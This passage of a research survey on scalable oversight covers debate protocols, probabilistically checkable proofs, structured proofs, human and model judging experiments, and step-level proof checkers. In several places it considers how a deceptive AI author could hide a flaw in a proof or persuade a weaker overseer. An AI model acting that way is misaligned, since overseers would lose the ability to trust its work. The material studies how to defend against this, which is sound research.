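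Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say about a leaf is to ask. This holds even if the checker sees the entire tree, has help from an honest Bob, and can question Alice without limit. If the checker asks the black box only m questions, there is always a set of leaves it is unlikely to ask about whose answers, if changed, would reverse the conclusion. When every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves ask the same question, changing those answers shifts the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right with a probability of 1 − δ both before and after the change, the checker therefore needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels (d = 3) and 90 percent reliability, that is at least 52 questions.

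### Why an ordinary proof is the worst case

The result of a majority vote can stay the same despite many errors, but a proof is valid only if every step is. Suppose a proof has q steps and Alice says that all of them hold. Reversing any one answer makes the proof invalid, so each step is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of at least 1. The total weight is therefore at least q. Giving every step a weight of exactly 1 meets all the conditions, so the sensitivity ρ equals q.

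Li and colleagues state this for a single split when they introduce the measure, noting that the AND function, which is true only if all n of its inputs are true, has a sensitivity of n when they all are. Extending it to a whole proof takes a further derivation from their two bounds. If every split produces q steps and there are d levels of splits, the tree has qᵈ leaves, and Bob has a 1/qᵈ chance of catching a single faulty one. Random sampling is therefore no better than checking every leaf, and the lower bound rules out any method that needs far fewer questions to a black box.

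| What Alice says about 99 sub-claims | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hold, and a majority must | 17 | about 4 | about 64 |
| 50 hold, and a majority must | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All hold, and all must | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The middle row shows that the problem also arises outside mathematics. An empirical claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99 is nearly as fragile as a proof, and Bob can win by pointing this out. Li and colleagues consider that reasonable, since people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and cannot survive an error in one of them, but fragility would be a poor reason to reject a theorem.

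Rearranging the proof does not help. The number of leaves, ρᵈ, is 1,024 whether the proof splits once into 1,024 steps or splits in two at each of ten levels. A second proof of the same theorem also adds little protection against a flaw that nobody can locate. If two independent proofs of 1,000 steps each contain one error, a step drawn at random from both has a 2 in 2,000 chance of being wrong, the same as the 1 in 1,000 chance with one proof.

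None of this applies when the challenger knows the flaw. If Bob has noticed that step 612 divides by zero, he names that step instead of drawing one at random, and the judge checks it. The lower bound doesn't contradict this, because it includes the black-box questions Bob needs to find the flaw as well as those the judge asks. Li and colleagues observe that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment on one of their trees, but would take time proportional to qᵈ. A computer may be able to handle that routinely for a proof with 970,299 short leaves. With 99 steps at each of ten levels, there would be about 10²⁰ leaves, too many to write out.

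### Spreading an error out, or checking every step

Random checks work badly on an ordinary proof because the error may be in only one place. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any formal proof so that an error appears in many places. They called the rewritten version a transparent proof, now known as a probabilistically checkable proof. They were motivated partly by proofs too long for one person to check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up an estimated 15,000 pages.

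The method relies on the fact that two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points. In the faulty factorization from Bastounis and colleagues, for example, (x − 1)(x + 1)² equals x³ − x² − x + 1 only at x = 1 and x = −1, so comparing the two at a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 has a 99.9 percent chance of showing that they differ. Babai and colleagues encode a record of the whole proof check in low-degree polynomials. A false record then breaks the required conditions at a large share of points, so a checker can look for errors by testing a few points at random.

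The time needed to rewrite the proof grows only slightly faster than the proof's length. The time for the final check grows as a power of the logarithm of that length, and the logarithm stays small for any proof that could exist. Even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm under 300. The 1991 paper summarizes the result as "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". Later work on the PCP theorem reduced the reading to three random bits per check. Each check has some chance of exposing a false proof, and repeating it raises that chance.

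The checker has to receive the theorem itself in an error-correcting code, which lets it recover the original statement from a slightly altered copy. Otherwise a valid proof of a slightly different theorem could pass, because the checker reads too little to notice the change. The encoding does not help if somebody formalized the wrong claim.

A greater obstacle for AI oversight is that the method needs explicit rules for every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that the PCP theorem fails when an argument depends on black-box human judgments. So does IP = PSPACE, the theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. To use these methods, someone would have to write human judgment as a program. This is why research on debate brought in a second AI.

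In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked when one AI is enough. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which developers may not be able to arrange. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no single-prover method can cover every computation that uses a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check them all.

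Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a share ε of the black-box answers change. The AI lists every question and answer the computation uses and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the AI from altering the list later. It then uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that the listed answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier opens about 1/ε random entries and asks people whether they are right. This protocol is secure only against an AI with limited (polynomial) computing power. A version that is secure without that limit needs more rounds and more work from the verifier.

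In the example with 99 papers, checking a random entry exposes a lie about one time in six. Bob's chance was one in four because he drew only from the papers Alice had counted in her favour, leaving out the other 33. For a proof, ε must be smaller than 1/q, so the verifier again has to check essentially every step. Chen and colleagues avoid this for sources whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, where a single question is enough even if the result is not robust. Any fixed database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to do it for human opinion.

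The other way to deal with an isolated error is to have a machine check every step, as the kernel of a proof assistant does. The work grows with the length of the proof rather than its logarithm, but the checker doesn't need luck to reach the faulty step, and people can still open the proof and read it. Re-encoding also requires a complete formal proof, so it saves only the final check. That could matter to someone like Buzzard, who needed to borrow a machine to compile the Fermat proof. Chen and colleagues note that short cryptographic proofs of computations are already widely used. In principle, a company could publish one to show that a kernel had accepted its proof.

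In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the fuzzier ones, provided these can be split in a stable way. Some arguments fit neither category. One misplaced comma can ruin a contract, just as one bad step can ruin a proof, but the contract's meaning depends on how a court would read it, which no proof kernel can check. The judge then needs either an opponent who can find the comma or someone who will read every line.

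## How mathematicians write and referee long proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs as prose, much as their predecessors did in the seventeenth century, and rely on colleagues to read every line and find the mistakes. Lamport (1993), in *How to Write a Proof*, proposed a hierarchical form that would make it harder to prove false statements. He had been proving that algorithms work correctly when several processes run at once. Such proofs are seldom deep but contain many details. In a later note on the paper, he recalls losing track of what he had and had not proved.

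### Numbered levels and named facts

In a prose proof, readers often cannot tell whether a sentence makes a new claim or justifies the last one, or which earlier facts it relies on. In Lamport's format, the author numbers every step and names the facts that justify it. A longer justification becomes a numbered list one level down, so step 3.3.4 is the fourth step in the proof of step 3.3. Each list ends with a step labelled Q.E.D., where the author explains why the steps above it prove the claim. In a proof by cases, the author must show there that the cases cover every possibility.

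The numbering also limits which earlier steps a step can use. Step 3.3.4 can use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3. It cannot use step 2.4.1, which the author may have proved under an assumption that held only there. Lamport (2011) finds in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* that proofs are easiest to read with about 4 to 10 steps per level. A proof six levels deep with ten steps in every list would have a million steps at the lowest level, but none of them could use more than 54 earlier steps, besides definitions, outside theorems and the assumptions in force. This should help a checker who cannot keep hundreds of pages in mind.

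Lamport demonstrates the method on a short proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. Spivak proves that a function f is increasing on an interval if its derivative f′(x), the slope of its graph at x, is positive throughout the interval. The proof uses the fact that somewhere between two points on a smooth curve, the curve has the same slope as the straight line joining them (the mean value theorem). Spivak chooses two points a and b in the interval with a < b, and shows that f(b) > f(a).

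When Lamport turned these sentences into numbered steps, he could not prove the first one. Spivak's definition allows an interval with only one point, or none, so a and b may not exist. The last step also fell short of the claim, because Spivak had not explained why comparing two points shows that f is increasing. Lamport fixed both problems by rewriting step 1. Slightly reworded, his new version is:

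1. It is enough to assume that a and b are points in the interval with a < b, and to prove that f(b) > f(a). *Reason: the definition of an increasing function.*
2. Some x between a and b has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). *Reason: step 1, the fact that f is differentiable on the interval, and the mean value theorem.*
3. f′(x) > 0 for every x between a and b. *Reason: step 1 and the hypothesis of the claim.*
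4. (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0. *Reason: steps 2 and 3.*
5. Q.E.D. *Reason: b − a > 0 by step 1, so step 4 gives f(b) > f(a), and step 1 then gives the claim.*

Each step looks fine. But a reader who asks why step 2 holds has to look up the mean value theorem, which requires f to be continuous from a to b (to have no jumps) as well as differentiable in between. Step 2 does not mention continuity. Opening it gives:

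- 2.1. f is differentiable from a to b, including both ends. *Reason: step 1, since f is differentiable on the whole interval.*
- 2.2. f is continuous from a to b, including both ends. *Reason: step 2.1 and the theorem that differentiable functions are continuous.*
- 2.3. Q.E.D. *Reason: steps 2.1 and 2.2 and the mean value theorem.*

The missing premise is true, but only because of another theorem, 36 pages earlier in Spivak's book. Without continuity, the step could fail. For example, a function that equals x from 0 up to 1 but drops to 0 at x = 1 has slope 1 everywhere in between, but the line joining its two ends is flat.

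A checker who saw only the top level could easily have missed the omission, even though every step at that level had a reason. Lamport advises authors to imagine a curious child who asks "why?" after each assertion. His rule of thumb is to expand a proof until the lowest steps are obvious, then go down one more level.

### Errors that rewriting exposed

Lamport's main evidence comes from his own work. He and Martín Abadi, a fellow computer scientist, had found the conventional proofs in one of their papers convincing. When they rewrote them in structured form, they found serious mistakes in almost every proof, though the theorems were correct. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched a convincing proof on the blackboard, then discovered that the conjecture was false when they tried to write it out that way.

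Lamport also tells of a half-page proof in John Kelley's well-known topology textbook. While preparing a class, he wrote five pages of explanation before finding that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later he reread it and could see nothing wrong, but when he began rewriting it in structured form, he found the mistake again within minutes. Another mathematician who tried this exercise took hours to find the error, which he noticed only when he typed up his structured proof to send to Lamport.

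This is one practitioner's experience, and because Lamport did not compare his structured proofs with equally detailed prose, it does not separate the effect of structure from that of careful rewriting. Other researchers have tested whether structure helps readers. Lamport was also checking the work of authors who wanted their proofs to be correct. In *Making Math More Rigorous*, Lamport (2022) concedes that if authors don't care whether their proofs are correct, nothing short of machine checking will keep them from making errors. The same might be true of an AI that has learned to persuade its overseer.

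Machine checking has found errors in Lamport's own proofs too. *Errors in published proofs* (Aagaard, 1994) reports that two researchers checked a 1986 proof about synchronizing clocks with a verification program and found errors in four of its five lemmas and in its main theorem. Lamport published that proof before he adopted the structured style, so the errors are not evidence against his method.

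Lamport has often said that about a third of published mathematics papers contain serious errors. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) traces the figure to 84 reviews written for *Mathematical Reviews* by George Bergman, an algebraist who read papers unusually carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews reported an incorrect proof or result, but only 11 reported an incorrect result. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) had already apologized for saying in talks that a third of papers contained incorrect theorems.

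The figure comes from one reviewer in one field, and the papers were not a random sample. Lamport counted 17 errors in the first 51 reviews on two occasions about 25 years apart, which reassures him. But the second time, he classified a borderline case so as to get the same number. The reviews also show that checking a proof's own steps would not catch every error. Two of the papers had incorrect theorems because they relied on results from other papers in which Bergman had found errors.

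### Why most mathematicians kept writing prose

Lamport first presented the method at a celebration of his former adviser's 60th birthday, where he recalls many people attacking him for trying to take the fun out of mathematics. He writes in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* that when he gave an updated talk at the 80th birthday, the audience was calmer but still not ready to change how they wrote proofs. Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* describes similar reactions to a 2014 talk in Heidelberg. Some mathematicians felt strongly that the style would damage the beauty of their work, and others thought it might suit simple proofs for teaching but not research.

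The style takes more space and more work. Adding reasons to Spivak's four sentences made the proof about 40 percent longer, even before Lamport expanded any step into smaller ones. Authors can no longer write "this case is similar to the previous one", so they have to find a general step that covers both cases.

Readers of structured proofs may also lose sight of the main idea. One referee found Lamport's long proofs "very tedious" and complained that they did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising ones. None of the paper's first reviewers had read the proofs, so the editor found another referee to read them. This referee thought the structured style might be the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable. In 2011, Lamport wrote that he could not recall an objection to structured proofs based on rational argument, though in 1993 he had granted that they did not seem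 ideal for people who want the important ideas without the details. His remedy is a short informal sketch, which an author can add at any level of the proof.

Some of these objections matter less for AI oversight. An AI can do the extra writing, and Lamport reported that the readers who liked the style best were sceptical ones reading to find errors, as an overseer does. But the referee's complaint still applies, because if trivial and surprising steps look alike, an overseer with limited time cannot tell which steps to check most closely.

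### When the referees run out of energy

No mathematician can check every result they use. They tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. Journals depend on referees, and a long enough proof can exhaust the referees.

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1993, Wu-Yi Hsiang published a 100-page proof in which other mathematicians soon found errors. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced another proof in 1998, with 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer code and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for more than four years and, according to MathWorld, were 99 percent certain that it was correct. They found no errors in the many parts they checked carefully, but Cambridge University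 Press reports that they lacked the time and energy to check everything.

The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. He wondered whether they might have reached a definite answer if the manuscript had been clearer from the beginning. Hales then started a project to check the whole proof by computer.

The basis for the 99 percent figure is unclear. Suppose the referees began with even odds that the proof had a single flaw, equally likely to be in any step, and never missed a flaw in a step they read. After checking 90 percent of the steps and finding nothing, they should still have put the chance of a flaw at about 9 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would have required checking about 99 percent of the steps. Much of their confidence probably came from the quality of the parts they had read. That quality is reasonable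 evidence about the unread steps if the author is honest, but a deceptive author could write most of a proof just as carefully and hide a flaw in the rest.

### One question about one step

Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians began checking it. Two months into the checking, according to Anthropic, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He had almost given up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would work. The proof he published in 1995 was 129 pages long. It took months of painstaking work to verify, according to Bailey (2026) in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

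The reviewer did not need to know how to repair the proof, and repairing it was far harder than asking the question. Sometimes the person asking does not even need to understand the step. Lamport once submitted a paper on an algorithm for sharing data between processes, and the editor, Fred Schneider, had trouble following some steps of the proof. After a couple of rounds of filling in those steps, Lamport discovered that the algorithm was wrong. He corrected it and wrote a proof they both believed. About fifteen years later, a researcher using a verification program found a small error in that proof too.

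Schneider's experience is the more encouraging of the two for a weaker overseer, but it depended on an honest author. Lamport found the mistake himself and admitted it. A deceptive author could have noticed the same mistake and filled the gap with something plausible.

### Agreeing on the step and not on the answer

In the dispute over the abc conjecture, experts have known for years which step is in question. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor. Roughly, it limits how often all three can be made up of high powers of small primes, as in 1 + 8 = 9. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University says he has proved it with his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. His critics dispute the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in his third paper on the theory. According to the mathematics wiki nLab, that corollary would imply the abc conjecture. The wiki's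 editors consider Mochizuki's proof of the corollary refuted by Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, who examined it in 2018.

*Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) treats the objections as misunderstandings. A journal accepted the 600-page proof in 2020, but Mochizuki was its chief editor (Scientific American, *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*). *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) argues that both sides are wrong. The proof needs many distinct versions of a certain structure. Joshi argues that Mochizuki never properly showed that these versions exist, and that Scholze and Stix wrongly concluded that they cannot. Joshi says his own work supplies what was missing.

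Breaking the step into smaller ones has not settled the matter so far. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) calls the step's logic very simple and divides the step in two by inserting a new statement, "Theorem 3.11.5". He has an outline of the second half in Lean and reports that it conveyed the logic to mathematicians who knew Lean well but his theory only superficially, but he considers the code too bare to release publicly yet.

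Project LANA, a separate group based at ZEN University in Japan, is also trying to formalize the theory. Two of its members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, led the formalization of one of Scholze's own theorems, according to ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026). In July 2026, the group reported that many members still found the step unclear and could not see, for example, why two calculations in it should be "tautologically equivalent". ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) says the group is suspending judgment because it cannot tell whether the proof has a gap or its own members do not understand the theory deeply enough. However, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist who blogs about the dispute, concluded in *Various and Sundry* (2026) that the group had identified a precise gap.

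A single question was enough to establish the gap in Wiles's proof because he agreed that it was there. Mochizuki does not accept that his own proof has a gap, and further questions have not changed his mind. A weaker overseer could avoid this deadlock by refusing any step it cannot confirm, but it would then reject some sound proofs that are badly explained. Even a complete Lean proof of the disputed step would settle the argument only if both sides agreed that its version of Theorem 3.11 matched the one in Mochizuki's paper.

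## Experiments with people who see one step at a time

Lamport's evidence for structured proofs came mostly from authors who had rewritten proofs themselves. Overseers usually read proofs rather than write them, and readers may benefit less from the format. Uri Leron proposed a similar layout for teaching in 1983. His version opens with an outline of the proof and adds short passages between levels to explain the author's choices. Education researchers recommended this layout for decades without evidence that it worked, until Fuller, Weber and colleagues tested it in *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014).

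### Do structured proofs help readers?

Fuller's team recruited 300 third- and fourth-year mathematics students at leading US universities. Each student read one of two proofs online, in either ordinary linear form or Leron's form, and then answered questions without looking back at it.

One of the proofs, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, illustrates what the format changes. If there were only finitely many such primes, one could construct a number M that none of them divides but that must have another such prime as a factor. The linear version opens with a fact about remainders that the reader needs only near the end. The structured version opens with the two properties M must have, then explains how to find M, and puts the fact about remainders at the bottom level.

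The other proof used calculus. Among students who read its structured version, 76 percent recognized a good summary, compared with 63 percent of those who read the linear version. On the primes proof, 63 percent of the structured group recognized the argument when it used specific primes, compared with 91 percent of the linear group. These were the only statistically significant differences. The questions closest to an overseer's work asked how the proofs justified their claims, and structure did not help with those. On the calculus proof, the structured group got 84 percent of them right and the linear group 85 percent. On the primes proof, the structured group got 40 percent right and the linear group 54 percent.

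Fuller and colleagues also interviewed 18 students who had read structured proofs, and 14 of them complained that the proofs jumped around. One kept drawing arrows from the top-level claims to the passages that proved them, because he had forgotten what step 2c was by the time he needed it. This problem should be smaller for an overseer who receives each step together with the premises it uses, but that overseer would lose the overview, which was the only thing that structure clearly improved.

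The students had almost no practice with the format, and some reviewers thought the structured proof about primes was needlessly complicated. The test also measured what students understood and remembered, not whether they could find a mistake.

Explaining every line may not help either. In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) gave 21 students a proof on a screen, with spoken commentary on each part, and gave 28 others the same proof on paper. The groups scored about equally well at first. Two weeks later, the commentary group's average had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18, and the other group's by 1.3. Eye-tracking in a second study suggested that students with commentary put less effort into the proof when they were not listening. An overseer doesn't need to remember a proof after judging it, but reduced effort is a more serious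 problem, especially if the commentary comes from an AI whose goal is to get its proof accepted.

Roy and colleagues also review evidence that undergraduates often fail to notice invalid steps. Some accept a proof of a theorem's converse as a proof of the theorem, and a few later admit that they didn't read the theorem first. But in one series of experiments, a short booklet that taught students to explain each line to themselves improved their understanding of later proofs.

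A study of school geometry had a more encouraging result. *Augmented Proof* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary two-column proofs, which list each statement beside its reason, with an interface that organized such proofs around familiar patterns in the diagram. Secondary school students who used the interface were significantly better at finding and correcting mistakes. Both versions had separate steps with reasons, so the benefit came from showing how the steps fit together.

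### Judging an argument about an unseen film review

Ought (2020) tested factored verification more directly. An Ought staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The staff member then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using sub-claims backed by quotations from the review. A second person who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

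Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. Some judged how likely a sub-claim was given the quotations, and others judged how likely the main claim was assuming all the sub-claims were true. The argument passed only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. At least four people judged every step. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When people judged the steps separately, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It therefore rarely accepted a false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones.

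Even this result is probably too favourable, because the team chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. A step passed if a rating close to the lowest it received was above 23 percent. When the rule instead required the rating a quarter of the way up from the lowest to be above 50 percent, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The results depended so much on the rule because people disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average rated most steps above 50 percent even when the claim was false.

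False alarms also accumulate when every step has to pass. If 10 of 24 sound arguments passed, each argument had about four steps, and errors were independent, then each sound step passed about 81 percent of the time. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2 percent of the time. The true figure could be higher, since some of the rejected arguments did contain weak steps.

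Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under the second rule and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims said that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The sub-claims therefore did not establish the main claim, and the judges assigned to check that step did not notice. The opponent could not tell them because the rules allowed only quotations, and it is hard to show by quoting a review that something is missing from it.

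Another argument quoted the words "kids" and "brats" as evidence that a film was about high-school activists. Details scattered throughout the review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters. A factored check of company records could miss an offence in the same way if the evidence were scattered across the records.

Among the 12 true claims that failed under the same rule, the evidence for half was too indirect for a small argument. For example, a reviewer can make it obvious over a whole paragraph that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence. Mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to eight of the failures. A strong AI might make fewer such mistakes, but it would also be better at hiding gaps in an argument.

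The experiment did not establish that further splitting helps. Arguments with sub-claims did slightly better than arguments consisting only of quotations, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The judges of the longer arguments also sometimes saw more text. Factored cognition depends on deeper trees doing clearly better in this comparison.

### Solving problems ten minutes at a time

In the relay trials, which ran from September to November 2018, people had to find solutions. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and code. In one problem, players had to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with the problem and the previous players' notes and code, then passed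 everything on to someone new. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. Progress was easier when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Participants began marking which notes others could skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. On the problem with the longest chain, 41 people made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code was still there at the end.

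The low success rate is hard to interpret. The players spent 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem. One person working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, so some chains may have had less time than a single programmer would have needed. Goldhaber later said he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. The trials were also a loose test of factored cognition, since every player saw the original problem. Ought (2018) described the project as a way to explore how people split up problems when nobody makes them use separate questions and answers.

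In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited the trials in an attack on the whole idea of factoring problems. He called the post an uncharitable rant and warned that his considered views were kinder. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. (Goldhaber and Evans also describe a problem that players solved in three turns by building on each other's work.)

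Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked at a company should have expected the trials to fail. For example, when a business owner hires a lawyer to draft a contract, the owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect a better contract from one person who knew both. He accepted that some work splits well, such as assembly-line work. But making AI safe by factoring would require splitting a great many problems, and even one that people cannot split might ruin the attempt.

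One commenter predicted the poor results before anyone played, because ten minutes seemed too short to explain a hard problem to the next person. The commenter would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute turns, but also argued that small groups of people are a poor guide to AI systems. Copies of one model need to work out a method of cooperation only once, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Repeated amplification could also imitate a tree with far more workers than any company has. Wentworth agreed about the shared method, and said researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. He doubted the argument from size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

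Another commenter, who had worked on many engineering teams, shared Wentworth's doubts. In their experience, ten people can design a complex product because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge. The commenter argued that the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it instead.

Checking is often easier than solving, and this matters more for structured proofs because whoever writes a proof has already split it into steps, so the overseer does not have to. Wentworth was also more optimistic about splitting mathematics than about splitting problems that involve the real world. These points answer much of his criticism, but not all of it. The judges in the film-review experiment did not have to do the splitting either, and they still accepted bad steps. The programmers who missed the faulty line in the relay were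 trying to make progress, not audit the code, but their failure suggests that someone with ten minutes may not find a small error if finding it requires understanding the whole program.

### Can a small model stand in for a human judge?

Wentworth also criticized debate, comparing it to an extremely long jury trial. Barnes and Christiano's experiments had shown how hard judging debates could be for people. Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker model as the judge, including when they train stronger models. The results show how people would do only if the model responds to arguments much as people do. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

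The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges picked a statement before the debate and again after reading all of it. The study involved 507 people in five set-ups, including consultancy and group discussion. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

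| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The human improvement, from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would also have raised a score that started below 50 percent, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. Accuracy improved more when Carro and colleagues counted the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, rising from 45.8 percent before debate to 65.3 percent after it. Confident judgments were also more accurate. Across the single-judge debates and the discussion groups, people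 were right 61.3 percent of the time after debate, but 75 percent when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

The paper's title also overstates the difference between people and models. GPT-5.2 improved, and so did two other models when the researchers instructed them to start from a general belief that was true in half the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9. Without such instructions, all the larger models were right far more often than people, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training, so debate had less room to help them. That does not explain why Gemma-3-4B, a small model, got worse. It started with the right answer almost three quarters of the time and fell to about chance after the debate.

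Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and Gemma-3-4B too far below them. However, the human judges were presumably the weakest, and debate seemed to help them. People and models differ in more than ability, so ability alone may not predict which judges benefit.

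This makes small models risky substitutes for human judges. Testing this kind of debate only on Gemma-3-4B would suggest that it misleads judges, and testing it only on GPT-5.2 would suggest that it helps them, but neither test would show how people respond. Researchers can use a small model as the actual overseer if they measure its errors, but to use it as a stand-in for people they need to test both on the same arguments. Those arguments should also resemble those the overseer will judge in practice. These debates were about single facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and the debaters had to defend assigned statements, so they could not look for the falsehoods most likely to fool a judge.

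Using several copies of the same model did not solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion. In panels of three copies, a copy that alone held the correct view abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong view corrected itself 17.7 percent of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent through discussion. The researchers had also given those judges different personas, so either the mix of models or the mix of personas could explain the gain.

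## Experiments with models that check reasoning step by step

A model can judge a chain of reasoning one step at a time, as Ought's human judges did with arguments about film reviews. Since 2025, several research groups have built checkers that work this way, usually comparing them with a model that reads the whole argument and gives a single verdict. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), whole-argument judging remains a strong baseline in mathematics, especially when the only question is whether to accept a solution. It is weak mainly when the argument is long or when someone needs to locate the mistake.

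### How to build a step checker

A typical checker extracts the steps from a text, identifies the premises each step needs, judges the steps, and combines the verdicts. It can make errors at every stage.

A model usually does the extraction, and it may repair or lose a mistake, as ChatGPT did when it put a faulty factorization into Lean. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to compare 50 proofs with finer-grained versions that the paper's system had made. Of the new versions, 43 kept the original proof's first error. In the other seven, even a perfect judge of the new steps might have missed that error or put it in the wrong place.

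A sound step looks unjustified if the checker leaves out a premise it depends on. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a proof that assumed linearity without saying so, as is conventional in its field. The model lacked knowledge of this convention, so it left linearity off the list of premises and could not verify the proof. Giving the checker everything that came before the step avoids this problem, but brings back much of the reading that splitting the proof into steps was meant to save.

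The judge may also lack the knowledge to assess a step. The same paper reports flawed proofs that made false mathematical claims look rigorous and plausible in areas the model did not know. Splitting such a proof into smaller steps does not supply the missing knowledge, which is a serious limitation for an overseer weaker than the proof's author.

Most checkers accept an argument only if every step passes, so false alarms accumulate as they did in Ought's experiment. Researchers also disagree about which steps count as faulty. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge each step assuming that the earlier ones are correct, and stop at the first error. A baseline prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tells the model to count every step that builds on an earlier error as wrong. If a solution says that 7 × 8 = 54 and then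 adds 6 to get 60, it has one faulty step by the first rule and two by the second. Scores under the two rules are therefore not comparable.

### A licence for every change

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, present a checker designed to expose unstated assumptions. One model answers a question, and another rewrites the answer as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far and includes a slot for the answer. Every step from one state to the next must be justified by a fact given in the problem, a computation, or a citation of a theorem or rule. A judge compares the lists before and after each step and decides whether the justification covers the entire change; it is not enough for the new line to be true.

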